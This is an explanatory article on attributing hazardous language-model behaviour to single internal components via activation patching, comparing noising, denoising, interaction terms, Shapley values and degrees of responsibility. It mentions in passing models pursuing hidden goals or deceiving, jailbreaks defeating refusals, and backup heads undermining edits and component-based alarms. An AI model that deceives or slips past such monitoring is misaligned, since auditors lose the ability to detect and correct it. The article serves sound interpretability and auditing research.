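# Attributing Hazardous AI Behaviour to Single Components When Components Interact

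## How a behaviour is traced to parts of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying and altering its internal parts. Safety researchers use it to look for the source of hazardous behaviour, meaning output or actions that could cause serious harm, such as harmful instructions, deception or the pursuit of a hidden goal. Some attribute such behaviour to one small part of a network. Their evidence is usually an experiment in which they replace that part's activity and measure how much the behaviour changes. The size of the change can depend on what the rest of the network is doing, so the result is harder to interpret than it looks.

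In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the aim of mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. They hoped this would help explain known safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector, so each token position carries a running sum of the original vector and every layer's output so far. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model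 converts the sum at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

A layer usually contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the mixture to the residual stream. The MLP block works on one position at a time and transforms the information accumulated there. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in all.

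Researchers also work with smaller parts. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), uses "neuron" for any single number in one of the network's activity vectors. Neurons are easy to list, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might be active for capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A concept may instead correspond to a direction, a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. These weights are not part of the original network, so researchers have to find them with a separate procedure.

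A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to express a layer's activity as a sum of many directions, with only a few active at once. Each learned direction is called an SAE feature. Here, a component is an internal part whose activity a researcher can replace on its own, such as an attention head, MLP block, neuron, direction or SAE feature.

The running sum has a consequence for every experiment on a component. Take one head in one layer. The attention block updates the stream as follows:

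stream after the block = stream before the block + output of this head + outputs of the layer's other heads

If a researcher replaces the output of this head, the other two terms do not change. Later layers still receive information about the prompt from earlier layers, along with the output of the neighbouring heads. These routes around the component are its bypass. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that the transformer's design gives every component a bypass.

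Unlike any of its smaller parts, the whole residual stream has no bypass. Mueller and colleagues note that if a researcher replaces the stream at every position after some layer with its values from another prompt, the model's output becomes exactly what it would have been for that other prompt. However, the full stream is too coarse a unit to explain much, so researchers are more interested in attributing behaviour to the smaller parts.

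A bypass can complicate attribution because later layers generally do not treat each term of the sum separately. An MLP block, for instance, may respond strongly to two signals together but hardly at all to either alone. A head's effect on the final answer can therefore depend on what else is in the stream when later layers process its output.

### Swapping one component's activity

An experiment on a component starts with a behaviour measure, written *Y*, which is a number that expresses how strongly the model shows the behaviour in a given run. A simple example is the difference between the logits of two possible next words, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" for the prompt "The Colosseum is in". This difference is positive when the logit of "Rome" is higher, and a component that raises both logits equally does not change it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*,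 Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this kind of measure most when several disagree.

The experiment also needs a target prompt (*a*), which brings out the behaviour, and a closely matched comparison prompt (*a'*), which does not. Many papers call these the clean and the corrupted prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in" can serve as the target and "The Louvre is in" as the comparison. The two differ only in the landmark, so the experiment can pick out components that deal with the landmark. A component that only detects that the text is English, or that the sentence is about a location, has the same activity on both prompts, so swapping it has no effect.

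Activation patching then takes three runs of the model:

1. The researcher runs the comparison prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activity of the component under test, say one attention head.
2. The researcher runs the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and records the behaviour measure, *Y(a)*.
3. The researcher runs the target prompt again. When the computation reaches the head, its output gives way to the saved value from the Louvre run. Every later layer then runs as usual on the altered sum, and the researcher records the measure once more.

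If the model favours Rome by 5 in the second run and by only 3 in the third, the patch has reduced the behaviour by 2 points. Researchers call this direction of patching noising, because the model runs the target prompt with a value inserted from the comparison prompt. The drop indicates how much the behaviour weakens when the head alone loses its target value.

Denoising is the reverse. The researcher saves the head's activity on the Colosseum prompt, runs the Louvre prompt, and inserts the saved value. If the patch reduces the model's preference for Paris over Rome from 5 points to 4, the head has moved the answer 1 point towards Rome. This measures how much of the behaviour the head can produce while the rest of the network is processing the Louvre prompt.

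The two invented results, 2 and 1, can both be correct even though they concern the same head and the same pair of prompts, because the bypass carried Colosseum information in one experiment and Louvre information in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this difference between the two directions important and underrated.

Ablation is a related, older procedure in which the researcher removes a component's contribution and checks whether the behaviour weakens. The researcher may set the component's activity to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on another prompt. The last option is the same operation as noising. Zero and mean ablation need no comparison prompt, but they remove everything the component contributes, including information unrelated to the behaviour, so a drop in the measure is harder to interpret.

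| Procedure | Prompt the model runs | Value the researcher inserts | Result of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Target | The component's value on the comparison prompt | How much of the behaviour disappears |
| Denoising | Comparison | The component's value on the target prompt | How much of the behaviour appears |
| Zero ablation | Target | Zeros | How much of the behaviour disappears |
| Mean ablation | Target | The component's average over a dataset | How much of the behaviour disappears |

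Researchers usually repeat the patch for every head or every MLP block, average over many prompt pairs, and rank the components by their scores. The highest-ranking ones become candidates for inclusion in a circuit, a set of components that together carry out the behaviour. A late component's high rank should be interpreted with care, because its saved activity already reflects the output of earlier layers. Denoising that one component can restore a behaviour to which several earlier components also contributed.

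### From gender bias to a standard test

Activation patching draws on causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed for questions such as the effects of a drug. A drug may act on an illness directly, but it may also give patients a headache for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the illness too. Mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin from the rest. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin has in the drug example. Earlier studies had often trained a classifier to detect some property in a network's activity, which showed that the information was present but not whether the network used it.

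Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They kept the nurse prompt, set one component's activity to its value on the man prompt, and measured how far the ratio moved. This is denoising, with the man prompt as the target. A researcher can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention, whereas a medical trial cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

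On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, patching 10 heads of GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all 144. The heads also seemed to work largely independently, since the sum of their separate effects came within about 11% of the effect of patching them all at once across the sizes of GPT-2.

For neurons, by contrast, the separate effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0 on sentences about professions, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons compound each other's effects. Some of the gap may come from their scale, which measures the proportional increase in a ratio. If two neurons each double the ratio, each scores 1, but together they quadruple it and score 3, even if neither influences the other. Still, the first well-known application of the method to language models included a case where the scores for single components gave almost no indication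 of their joint effect.

Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularising causal experiments on the insides of language models. The technique, patching, spread under several names, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents it as the main technique of the causal approach, with applications ranging from factual recall to the representation of truth in Meta's LLaMA-2. *PatchLens* (2026) introduces it to non-experts using the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe patching and the methods derived from it as the field's de facto standard for assigning causal credit and ranking components, though their own results concern what the scores from these methods leave out.

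### Why an auditor wants a component's name

A safety auditor (anyone who has to judge whether a model is safe to use) can often establish by testing the model from the outside that a hazardous behaviour occurs. Attributing the behaviour to a component is meant to offer several further benefits, and each requires the attribution to be correct in a somewhat different sense.

The most direct use of tracing a behaviour is to change the model. If one direction produces harmful instructions, the developer can suppress it and leave the rest of the network alone. Mueller and colleagues list localisation and editing among the main goals of the field. An edit can succeed without the editor knowing how the component works, as long as it reduces the behaviour and preserves other abilities. A large patching score does not guarantee that the behaviour will stay reduced, because other heads sometimes take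 over the function of a head that a researcher disables.

An auditor may also want to monitor the component while the model is in use and raise an alarm when its activity is high. This works only if the activity rises whenever the behaviour is about to occur, and seldom otherwise. If the component produces the behaviour only in combination with a second component, the alarm will go off in many harmless conversations. If the model can also produce the behaviour without this component, the alarm will miss some harmful conversations.

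Predicting when a behaviour will return is harder. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, a model may refuse a request because of an internal concept of toxicity, or because of something superficial that often accompanies toxic requests, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A model using either mechanism can pass the same test set, but the first mechanism is much more likely to work safely on unfamiliar requests. An auditor who knows which component is responsible, and what activates it, can better predict the behaviour. Patching alone allows only limited predictions because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, its results apply to the kinds of prompts the researcher tested.

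Finally, an auditor may have to explain why a single run went wrong. Effects averaged over a thousand prompts may be of little help here. A component with a negligible average effect can still have been decisive in that run, because the other components happened to be in a state that let its output affect the result.

### When the effect depends on the rest

The dependence on other components can be large even in a small, well-studied model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a task in which the model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", and they measured the behaviour as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. No name occurs twice in the comparison prompts, so nothing in them indicates which name should come next.

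One head in the tenth layer, which researchers label L9H9 because they count from zero, was already known to copy the right name to the output. Under denoising, L9H9 had an average effect of 2.575, the highest of all the heads. Under noising, its effect was 0.294, which ranked twelfth. A researcher who ran only the denoising experiment would report L9H9 as the most important head in the network, but one who ran only the noising experiment would report it as a minor contributor and might leave it off a short list of heads to investigate.

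Both figures are correct measurements of the same head on the same sentences. They differ because the rest of the network was in a different state, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the gap between them as a separate quantity, the interaction between the head and its bypass. A wrong attribution matters little to an auditor when the behaviour is naming a person or a verb. When the behaviour is hazardous, a developer may edit the model, install an alarm or approve a release based on one such score. The auditor therefore has to decide whether a behaviour can be attributed to a component whose effect depends on other components. Rejecting every such attribution would be too strict, since every component in a transformer has a bypass and few would qualify. If the auditor accepted them all, the component blamed would depend on the choice between noising and denoising.

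## What it means to hold one component responsible

An auditor who reads that component C causes a hazardous behaviour needs to know what the researcher means, because the statement could have at least five meanings, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The behaviour fails without C | The researcher removes C and the behaviour stops |
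| Sufficiency | C alone produces the behaviour | The researcher activates C on a harmless prompt and the behaviour appears |
| Share | C accounts for a certain fraction of the behaviour | The researcher divides C's effect by the total effect |
| Repair | Changing C is a good way to stop the behaviour | The developer edits C, then tests the behaviour and the model's other abilities |
| Storage | The information relevant to the behaviour is in C | The researcher trains a classifier that detects it in C's activity |

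None of these claims entails any of the others. To see this, imagine a component for which one claim is true and the other four are false:

- Only necessity: C gives the same output on every prompt, and later layers cannot work without it. The model cannot write harmful instructions without C, but it cannot write anything else either, so removing C is a poor repair. C's constant output carries no information about the prompt and produces nothing by itself. If the argument against shares discussed below is right, C has no definite share either.
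- Only sufficiency: C is idle in ordinary runs, and other components produce the behaviour. If a researcher forces C to a high value on a harmless prompt, however, the behaviour appears.
- Only a share: a harmful answer leads the alternatives by ten points, and C adds one of those points on every prompt, harmful or not. The model gives the answer with or without C, and one point would not be enough to produce it.
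- Only repair: C is idle on every prompt and plays no part in the behaviour. When a developer switches it on permanently, the model stops giving harmful instructions and otherwise works as before.
- Only storage: earlier layers pass C the information that a request is harmful, but no later layer uses C's output.

Real components are seldom so extreme, but researchers do find cases where one claim holds and another does not. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) mentions evidence that the components with the largest causal effects are not always the best places to edit a model.

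### How far the evidence for each claim reaches

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. The paper sorts claims by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

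On the rung of association, a researcher asks whether a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activity. If it can, refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still have no influence on refusal, because an earlier layer could encode another concept that affects both the layer's activity and refusal.

In an intervention, the researcher replaces a layer's activity and compares refusal rates. If the rate changes, intervening on that layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. But there may be other refusal mechanisms, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Similarly, if ablating a circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts, ablating a different circuit might change it too.

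Counterfactual questions are about a single run. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds on a particular prompt, an auditor might ask what change in activity would have made the model refuse. The answer may not apply to other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Mueller points out that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers have complete control over the computation. The two positions are compatible if they concern different claims. An auditor can rerun the failed prompt with component C replaced and observe the result, but this does not show what other replacements would have done, or whether C carries the concept that the researcher named it after.

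### When both are needed and when either is enough

Even a researcher who can run every intervention has trouble assigning each component a share of the responsibility. Suppose components A and B are both active on a target prompt, and the behaviour measure *Y* is 1 if the model shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

If the behaviour needs both components, removing A takes *Y* from 1 to 0, so A seems to account for 100% of the behaviour. Removing B does the same, so the shares sum to 200%. If either component is enough, removing only one changes nothing because the other is still active. Both components then score 0%, although removing them together would stop the behaviour.

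Adding the components one at a time to a run in which both are inactive gives the opposite scores. Each component adds nothing by itself if the behaviour needs both, but produces the whole behaviour if either is enough. Noising and denoising would therefore disagree completely about each component.

Epidemiologists have dealt with sums above 100% for decades. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a sufficient cause as a complete mechanism, a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease. Each condition in the set is a component cause. Their invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years, are as follows:

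| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate would fall from 12 to 3 if they had not smoked, so 75% of cases are attributable to smoking. It would fall from 12 to 4 if they had not drunk alcohol, so 67% are attributable to drinking. These shares add up to 142% because cases that required both causes are counted twice. Rothman and Greenland conclude that such a sum has no upper limit.

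They also describe a mistake that an auditor could easily repeat. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that occupational exposures cause as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left for occupational exposures. Their objection would hold only if every case had a single cause. Similarly, if removing one attention head reduces a behaviour by 80%, other heads may still account for much more than the remaining 20%.

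### Causes that a removal test misses

Philosophers call it overdetermination when an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if one of them had missed. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

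Mueller describes how this could occur in a network. Two neurons both raise the activity of a third component, whose response levels off. Either neuron alone brings that component close to its maximum, so the other adds very little. A researcher who removes one neuron at a time sees small effects and may conclude that neither matters. The neurons need not have the same function. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, yet both could help the model predict country names on a narrow set of prompts. A researcher could tell them apart by using more varied prompts.

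Preemption is a different kind of redundancy. Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Backup attention heads, which take over when a researcher disables another head, behave like Billy's rock. Mueller expects a simple removal test to find the main component and miss its backup. That is right if the backup compensates only partly, because removing the main component then weakens the behaviour. If the backup compensates fully, the test misses the main component too, because the behaviour continues at full strength.

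To find more of these causes, Mueller recommends removing a component when it is active and also injecting high activity into it when it is inactive. A component becomes a candidate if removing it weakens the behaviour or if injecting activity into it produces the behaviour. In the two-component cases above, this rule finds both components, whether the behaviour needs both or either is enough. The researcher should still report which test each component passed, because passing the removal test is evidence that a component is necessary, while passing the injection test is evidence that it is sufficient. Researchers can also remove the components already found and search again for backups. Testing every combination is impossible in a network of realistic size, so Mueller suggests a greedy search that builds a set one component at a time.

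It is unclear how often removal tests miss causes in practice. Mueller acknowledges that, when he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had found preemption and considerable redundancy. Causes in a network often add up, and then each has a measurable effect that a removal test can find. Mueller argues that even a few misses could matter, because networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, so the misses would not be random. This would especially concern an auditor if hazardous behaviours were among the more redundant ones, but Mueller gives no evidence on whether they are.

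A researcher might also try to establish responsibility link by link, by showing that A affects B and that B affects the output. Mueller uses an example from philosophy to explain why this is unreliable. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. He survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, A may strongly affect B while also triggering something that cancels B's effect on the output.

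Ignoring such links altogether would be a mistake, though. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, researchers had found a feature that helps the model continue a numbered list, but their circuit did not explain where the feature came from. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the final answer. He found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. These features help explain the behaviour even though the original circuit left them out.

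### The argument against dividing responsibility

If single-component scores can sum to 200% or to zero, one might look for a better way to calculate shares. The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought that for some causes there are no shares to find. His target in Lewontin (1974), *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, was the attempt to divide human traits between genes and environment. The argument has four steps:

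1. A single result, such as the height of one plant, comes from several causes operating together.
2. To give each cause a share, we must be able to identify what it contributed separately from the others. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can count the bricks that each man laid.
3. Causes that interact make no separate contributions. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick does not measure how much of the wall each man built.
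4. Interacting causes of a single result therefore have no shares.

Geneticists usually ask instead how much of the variation in a population is associated with variation in genes and how much with variation in environment. The answer is a number, but Lewontin objects that it depends on which genes and environments happen to be common. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl that requires both a particular set of genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, calls the trait environmental.

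Average patching scores have the same weakness. Suppose a harmful behaviour needs both components A and B, and A is active on every prompt in two test sets. B is active on 90% of the prompts in the first set and 10% in the second. Removing A stops the behaviour on 90% of prompts in the first set and 10% in the second, although A works the same way in both.

A component's high share of the variation is also a poor guide to how to fix the behaviour. Lewontin notes that a trait whose variation is entirely genetic in some population may still change completely with a simple change of environment. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder, but Rothman and Greenland point out that a suitable diet can prevent the intellectual disability it may cause. A developer may likewise be able to stop a behaviour by changing something other than the highest-scoring component.

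The argument still allows responsibility to be divided into shares when causes do not interact. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988), Sober considers whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This has an answer in classical physics, because separate laws give the two forces and the forces add. Whether responsibility can be divided among a network's components in the same way depends on how closely they resemble these forces. Vig and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the effects of attention heads roughly added up, but those of neurons did not. Checking that effects add up is only a first test for interactions, because interactions that strengthen the behaviour can cancel those that weaken it.

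Some philosophers defend degrees of causation more generally. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, observes that we readily ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, holds that causation itself has no degrees but that causes can contribute to an effect to different extents, which he analyses in terms of probability. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, questions the assumption that causation has degrees, which some theorists rely on when they argue that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war.

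Responsibility is easy to divide among the factories because their discharges add up. It is harder to divide among components that interact. If contribution means how close a component is to being necessary for the behaviour, component A contributes more when the behaviour needs both components than when either is enough, but the reverse is true if contribution means how close a component is to being sufficient. The measurements are the same under both definitions, so we cannot use them to choose between the two.

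Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for not clearly separating effects from the measurable factors behind them. In his view, this hides how hard it is to identify the particular genetic and environmental factors responsible for observed differences between varieties and locations. The criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the step about bricks and mortar.

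An auditor often doesn't need to divide responsibility into shares. As Rothman and Greenland point out, blocking a cause that is neither necessary nor sufficient may still prevent a substantial amount of disease. Likewise, editing a component that takes part in only some harmful runs may still prevent a substantial amount of harm. The auditor needs to know how much harm the edit prevents and what else it changes, and can measure both directly.

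### Two rules that assign a number anyway

A researcher who still wants one number per component can adopt a rule for calculating it. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is probably the best known. Start with every component inactive, switch them on one at a time, and record how much *Y* changes when A's turn comes. The change may depend on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. With two components, the formula is:

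Shapley value of A = ½ × [*Y*(A alone) − *Y*(neither)] + ½ × [*Y*(both) − *Y*(B alone)]

If the behaviour needs both components, A's value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1, or one half. If either component is enough, A's value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, which is also one half. B has the same value as A in each case. The values always sum to the total change, but here they are identical for two networks that need different repairs: removing either component stops the behaviour in the first network, but both must be removed in the second. The formula averages A's effect when B is absent with its effect when B is present, so the result doesn't show the difference between the two effects, which measures the interaction.

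Applied to the cancer rates, the rule divides the 11 additional cases among smoking drinkers into 6 for smoking and 5 for alcohol. The 6 is the average of the 3 cases smoking adds among non-drinkers and the 9 it adds among drinkers, so neither group's rate would be 6 lower if its smokers had not smoked.

There is a good argument for the rule when the aim is to avoid missing a cause. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, consider grass that is wet from both rain and a sprinkler. Changing either one alone leaves the grass wet, so testing them one at a time reveals no cause. Their version of the Shapley value considers changes to several variables together. They prove that it gives zero to any variable that could not have affected the outcome, and that in almost all causal models it gives a non-zero value wherever another method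 with this property would. It is therefore useful for listing candidate causes, but the scores do not show which candidates a developer must change together.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a rule that distinguishes the two networks. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+*k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause, and anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

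When the behaviour needs both A and B, it already depends on each, so *k* is 0 and each has responsibility 1. When either is enough, the researcher must remove one before the behaviour depends on the other, so *k* is 1 and each has responsibility 1/2. These numbers measure how close each component comes to being necessary. They are not shares, since they sum to 2 in the first case and to 1 in the second.

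Preemption, in which one cause acts before a backup can, requires an extra condition. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw responsibility 1/2 and Billy's throw 0. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would break only because Billy's rock hit it, but his rock never actually hit. Their definition holds that fact fixed, which excludes his throw as a cause. A model that records who threw, but not whose rock hit, gives both throws 1/2. The equivalent for a network is a record of whether the backup component was active in the original run.

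| Situation | Effect of removing A, B | Effect of adding A, B alone | Shapley value of A, B | Responsibility of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs both | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| Either is enough, and both act | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| A acts, and B is a perfect backup | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | ½, ½ | ½, 0 |

The rule also matches human judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation in the social sciences, describes experiments in which people judged the responsibility of individuals in groups. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the participants' answers better than a simple counterfactual test. This supports the rule as an account of how people assign responsibility to one another, but it is not evidence that the rule picks out the right component to edit.

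The rule has two further drawbacks for an auditor. It requires an outcome that either happens or does not, so a graded measure such as a logit difference needs a threshold, and moving the threshold can change *k*. It also gives responsibility 1 to anything the outcome depends on, including parts of the network that every output needs. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes into account what is normal or typical. Comparing matched prompts serves a similar purpose in patching.

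Even a correct degree of responsibility can mislead a developer about what to fix. B, the backup in the last row of the table, scores 0 because it did not produce the behaviour in that run. If the developer removes only A, B will produce the behaviour in the next run.

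## Splitting one component's effect into a pure part and an interaction

Noising and denoising can give very different scores for the same component. A researcher can measure the gap by running the model four times on each pair of prompts. These runs show how much the behaviour changes when only the component moves to its target value, how much it changes when only the bypass does, and how much the effect of moving both differs from the sum of those two changes.

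### Four runs for one component

Let *M* be the component under test, say an attention head. Its activity is *M(a)* on the target prompt and *M(a')* on the comparison prompt. The bypass also has one set of values on each prompt. Since a researcher can combine either value of the head with either state of the bypass, there are four scores to record:

| Score | Value of the component | Values of the bypass | How the researcher obtains it |
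|---|---|---|---|
| *Y(a')* | Comparison | Comparison | Ordinary run of the comparison prompt |
| *Y(a', M(a))* | Target | Comparison | Denoising |
| *Y(a, M(a'))* | Comparison | Target | Noising |
| *Y(a)* | Target | Target | Ordinary run of the target prompt |

The first item in the brackets is the prompt the model runs, and the second, if there is one, is the inserted value. *Y(a)* equals *Y(a, M(a))* because inserting the value the head already had changes nothing.

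The split requires only modest extra computation. All components share the same two ordinary runs, and each needs two patched runs of its own. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that makes 290 runs per prompt pair, compared with 146 for noising alone.

### The parts of the total effect

Four differences between these scores have names:

- TE = *Y(a)* − *Y(a')*. The total effect is the whole change in behaviour between the two prompts.
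- PIE = *Y(a', M(a))* − *Y(a')*. The pure indirect effect is the change when only the component moves to its target value. Denoising measures it.
- PDE = *Y(a, M(a'))* − *Y(a')*. The pure direct effect is the change when only the bypass moves to its target values.
- TIE = *Y(a)* − *Y(a, M(a'))*. The total indirect effect is the change when the component moves to its target value and the bypass already has its own. Noising measures it.

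The terms "direct" and "indirect" come from mediation analysis, in which an indirect effect passes through the mediator and a direct effect does not. The terms fit transformers loosely, since the "direct" effect may pass through dozens of other heads and MLP blocks.

If the component and the bypass contributed independently, moving both would change the behaviour by PIE + PDE. The mediated interaction (INT) is the difference between the actual change and this sum. In terms of the four scores, Vaidvanathan and colleagues define it as

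INT = *Y(a)* − *Y(a', M(a))* − *Y(a, M(a'))* + *Y(a')*

To check that the three parts make up the total effect, write them out and cancel:

PIE + PDE + INT
= [*Y(a', M(a))* − *Y(a')*] + [*Y(a, M(a'))* − *Y(a')*] + [*Y(a)* − *Y(a', M(a))* − *Y(a, M(a'))* + *Y(a')*]
= *Y(a)* − *Y(a')*
= TE

Both patched scores appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. *Y(a')* appears twice with a minus and once with a plus, which leaves −*Y(a')*.

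The same method gives the relation between noising and denoising:

PIE + INT
= [*Y(a', M(a))* − *Y(a')*] + [*Y(a)* − *Y(a', M(a))* − *Y(a, M(a'))* + *Y(a')*]
= *Y(a)* − *Y(a, M(a'))*
= TIE

So the noising score always equals the denoising score plus INT. This follows from arithmetic alone, with no assumption about the model. For L9H9, the GPT-2 head that scored 2.575 under denoising and 0.294 under noising, INT is −2.281.

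### Same total, opposite scores

Suppose *Y* expresses how strongly a model favours answering a harmful request over refusing it. It is 0 on the comparison prompt and 6 on the target prompt, and a researcher tests one head. In the order of the table above, the four scores are 0, 1, 1 and 6. Then:

- PIE = 1 − 0 = 1, so denoising credits the head with 1/6 of the total effect.
- PDE = 1 − 0 = 1.
- INT = 6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = +4.
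- TIE = 6 − 1 = 5, so noising credits the head with 5/6.

Neither the head nor its bypass does much alone, but together they produce a strong preference for answering.

Now suppose the scores are 0, 5, 5 and 6. PIE and PDE are both 5, INT is 6 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −4, and TIE is 1. Denoising attributes 5/6 of the effect to the head, and noising attributes 1/6. The head and the bypass can each produce most of the behaviour alone, so the model loses little of it when the researcher removes the head's target value.

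These two cases lie between the extremes in which the behaviour needs both and in which either is enough:

| *Y(a')*, *Y(a', M(a))*, *Y(a, M(a'))*, *Y(a)* | PIE | PDE | INT | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0 | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 1, 6 | 1 | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| 0, 3, 3, 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| 0, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical counterpart to the top row, taken from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works.

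The Shapley value hides all these differences. It gives the head PIE plus half of INT, which is 3 in every row.

Averages can also hide interactions. Suppose a head scores 0, 1, 1 and 6 on half of the prompt pairs and 0, 5, 5 and 6 on the other half. The average scores are 0, 3, 3 and 6, which give an average INT of 0. The head therefore seems to work independently of its bypass, although it does so on none of the prompts. This could realistically happen because effects vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit that Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of PIE was larger than its mean. A researcher should therefore look at the distribution of INT as well as its average.

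TIE is the relevant score for a developer who wants to stop the head from reacting to harmful requests, because it gives the expected reduction from that edit. In the case with scores of 0, 5, 5 and 6, the edit would remove only 1 of the 6 points. PIE is more relevant if the developer worries that something might activate the head during an otherwise harmless conversation, where the same head could add 5 points.

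### Why the interaction belongs to both

It is tempting to read "TIE = PIE + INT" as a statement that noising measures the component's true effect plus some contamination. But the four terms of INT can be grouped in two ways:

INT = [*Y(a)* − *Y(a, M(a'))*] − [*Y(a', M(a))* − *Y(a')*]

INT = [*Y(a)* − *Y(a', M(a))*] − [*Y(a, M(a'))* − *Y(a')*]

With the first grouping, INT is how much the component's effect grows when the bypass moves to its target values. With the second, it is how much the bypass's effect grows when the component moves to its target value. These amounts are always equal, so the measurements provide no basis for assigning INT to one side rather than the other.

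Noising counts the whole interaction (INT) towards whichever component the researcher tests. Suppose the score is 0 with neither the head nor the bypass active, 1 with either one alone, and 6 with both, so that INT is 4 points. Noising either component removes 5 points, and the two effects add up to 10 even though the full score is only 6. Denoising counts INT towards neither component, so its two effects add up to only 2. In Rothman and Greenland's cancer example, the interaction is the 6 cases that counted towards both smoking and alcohol.

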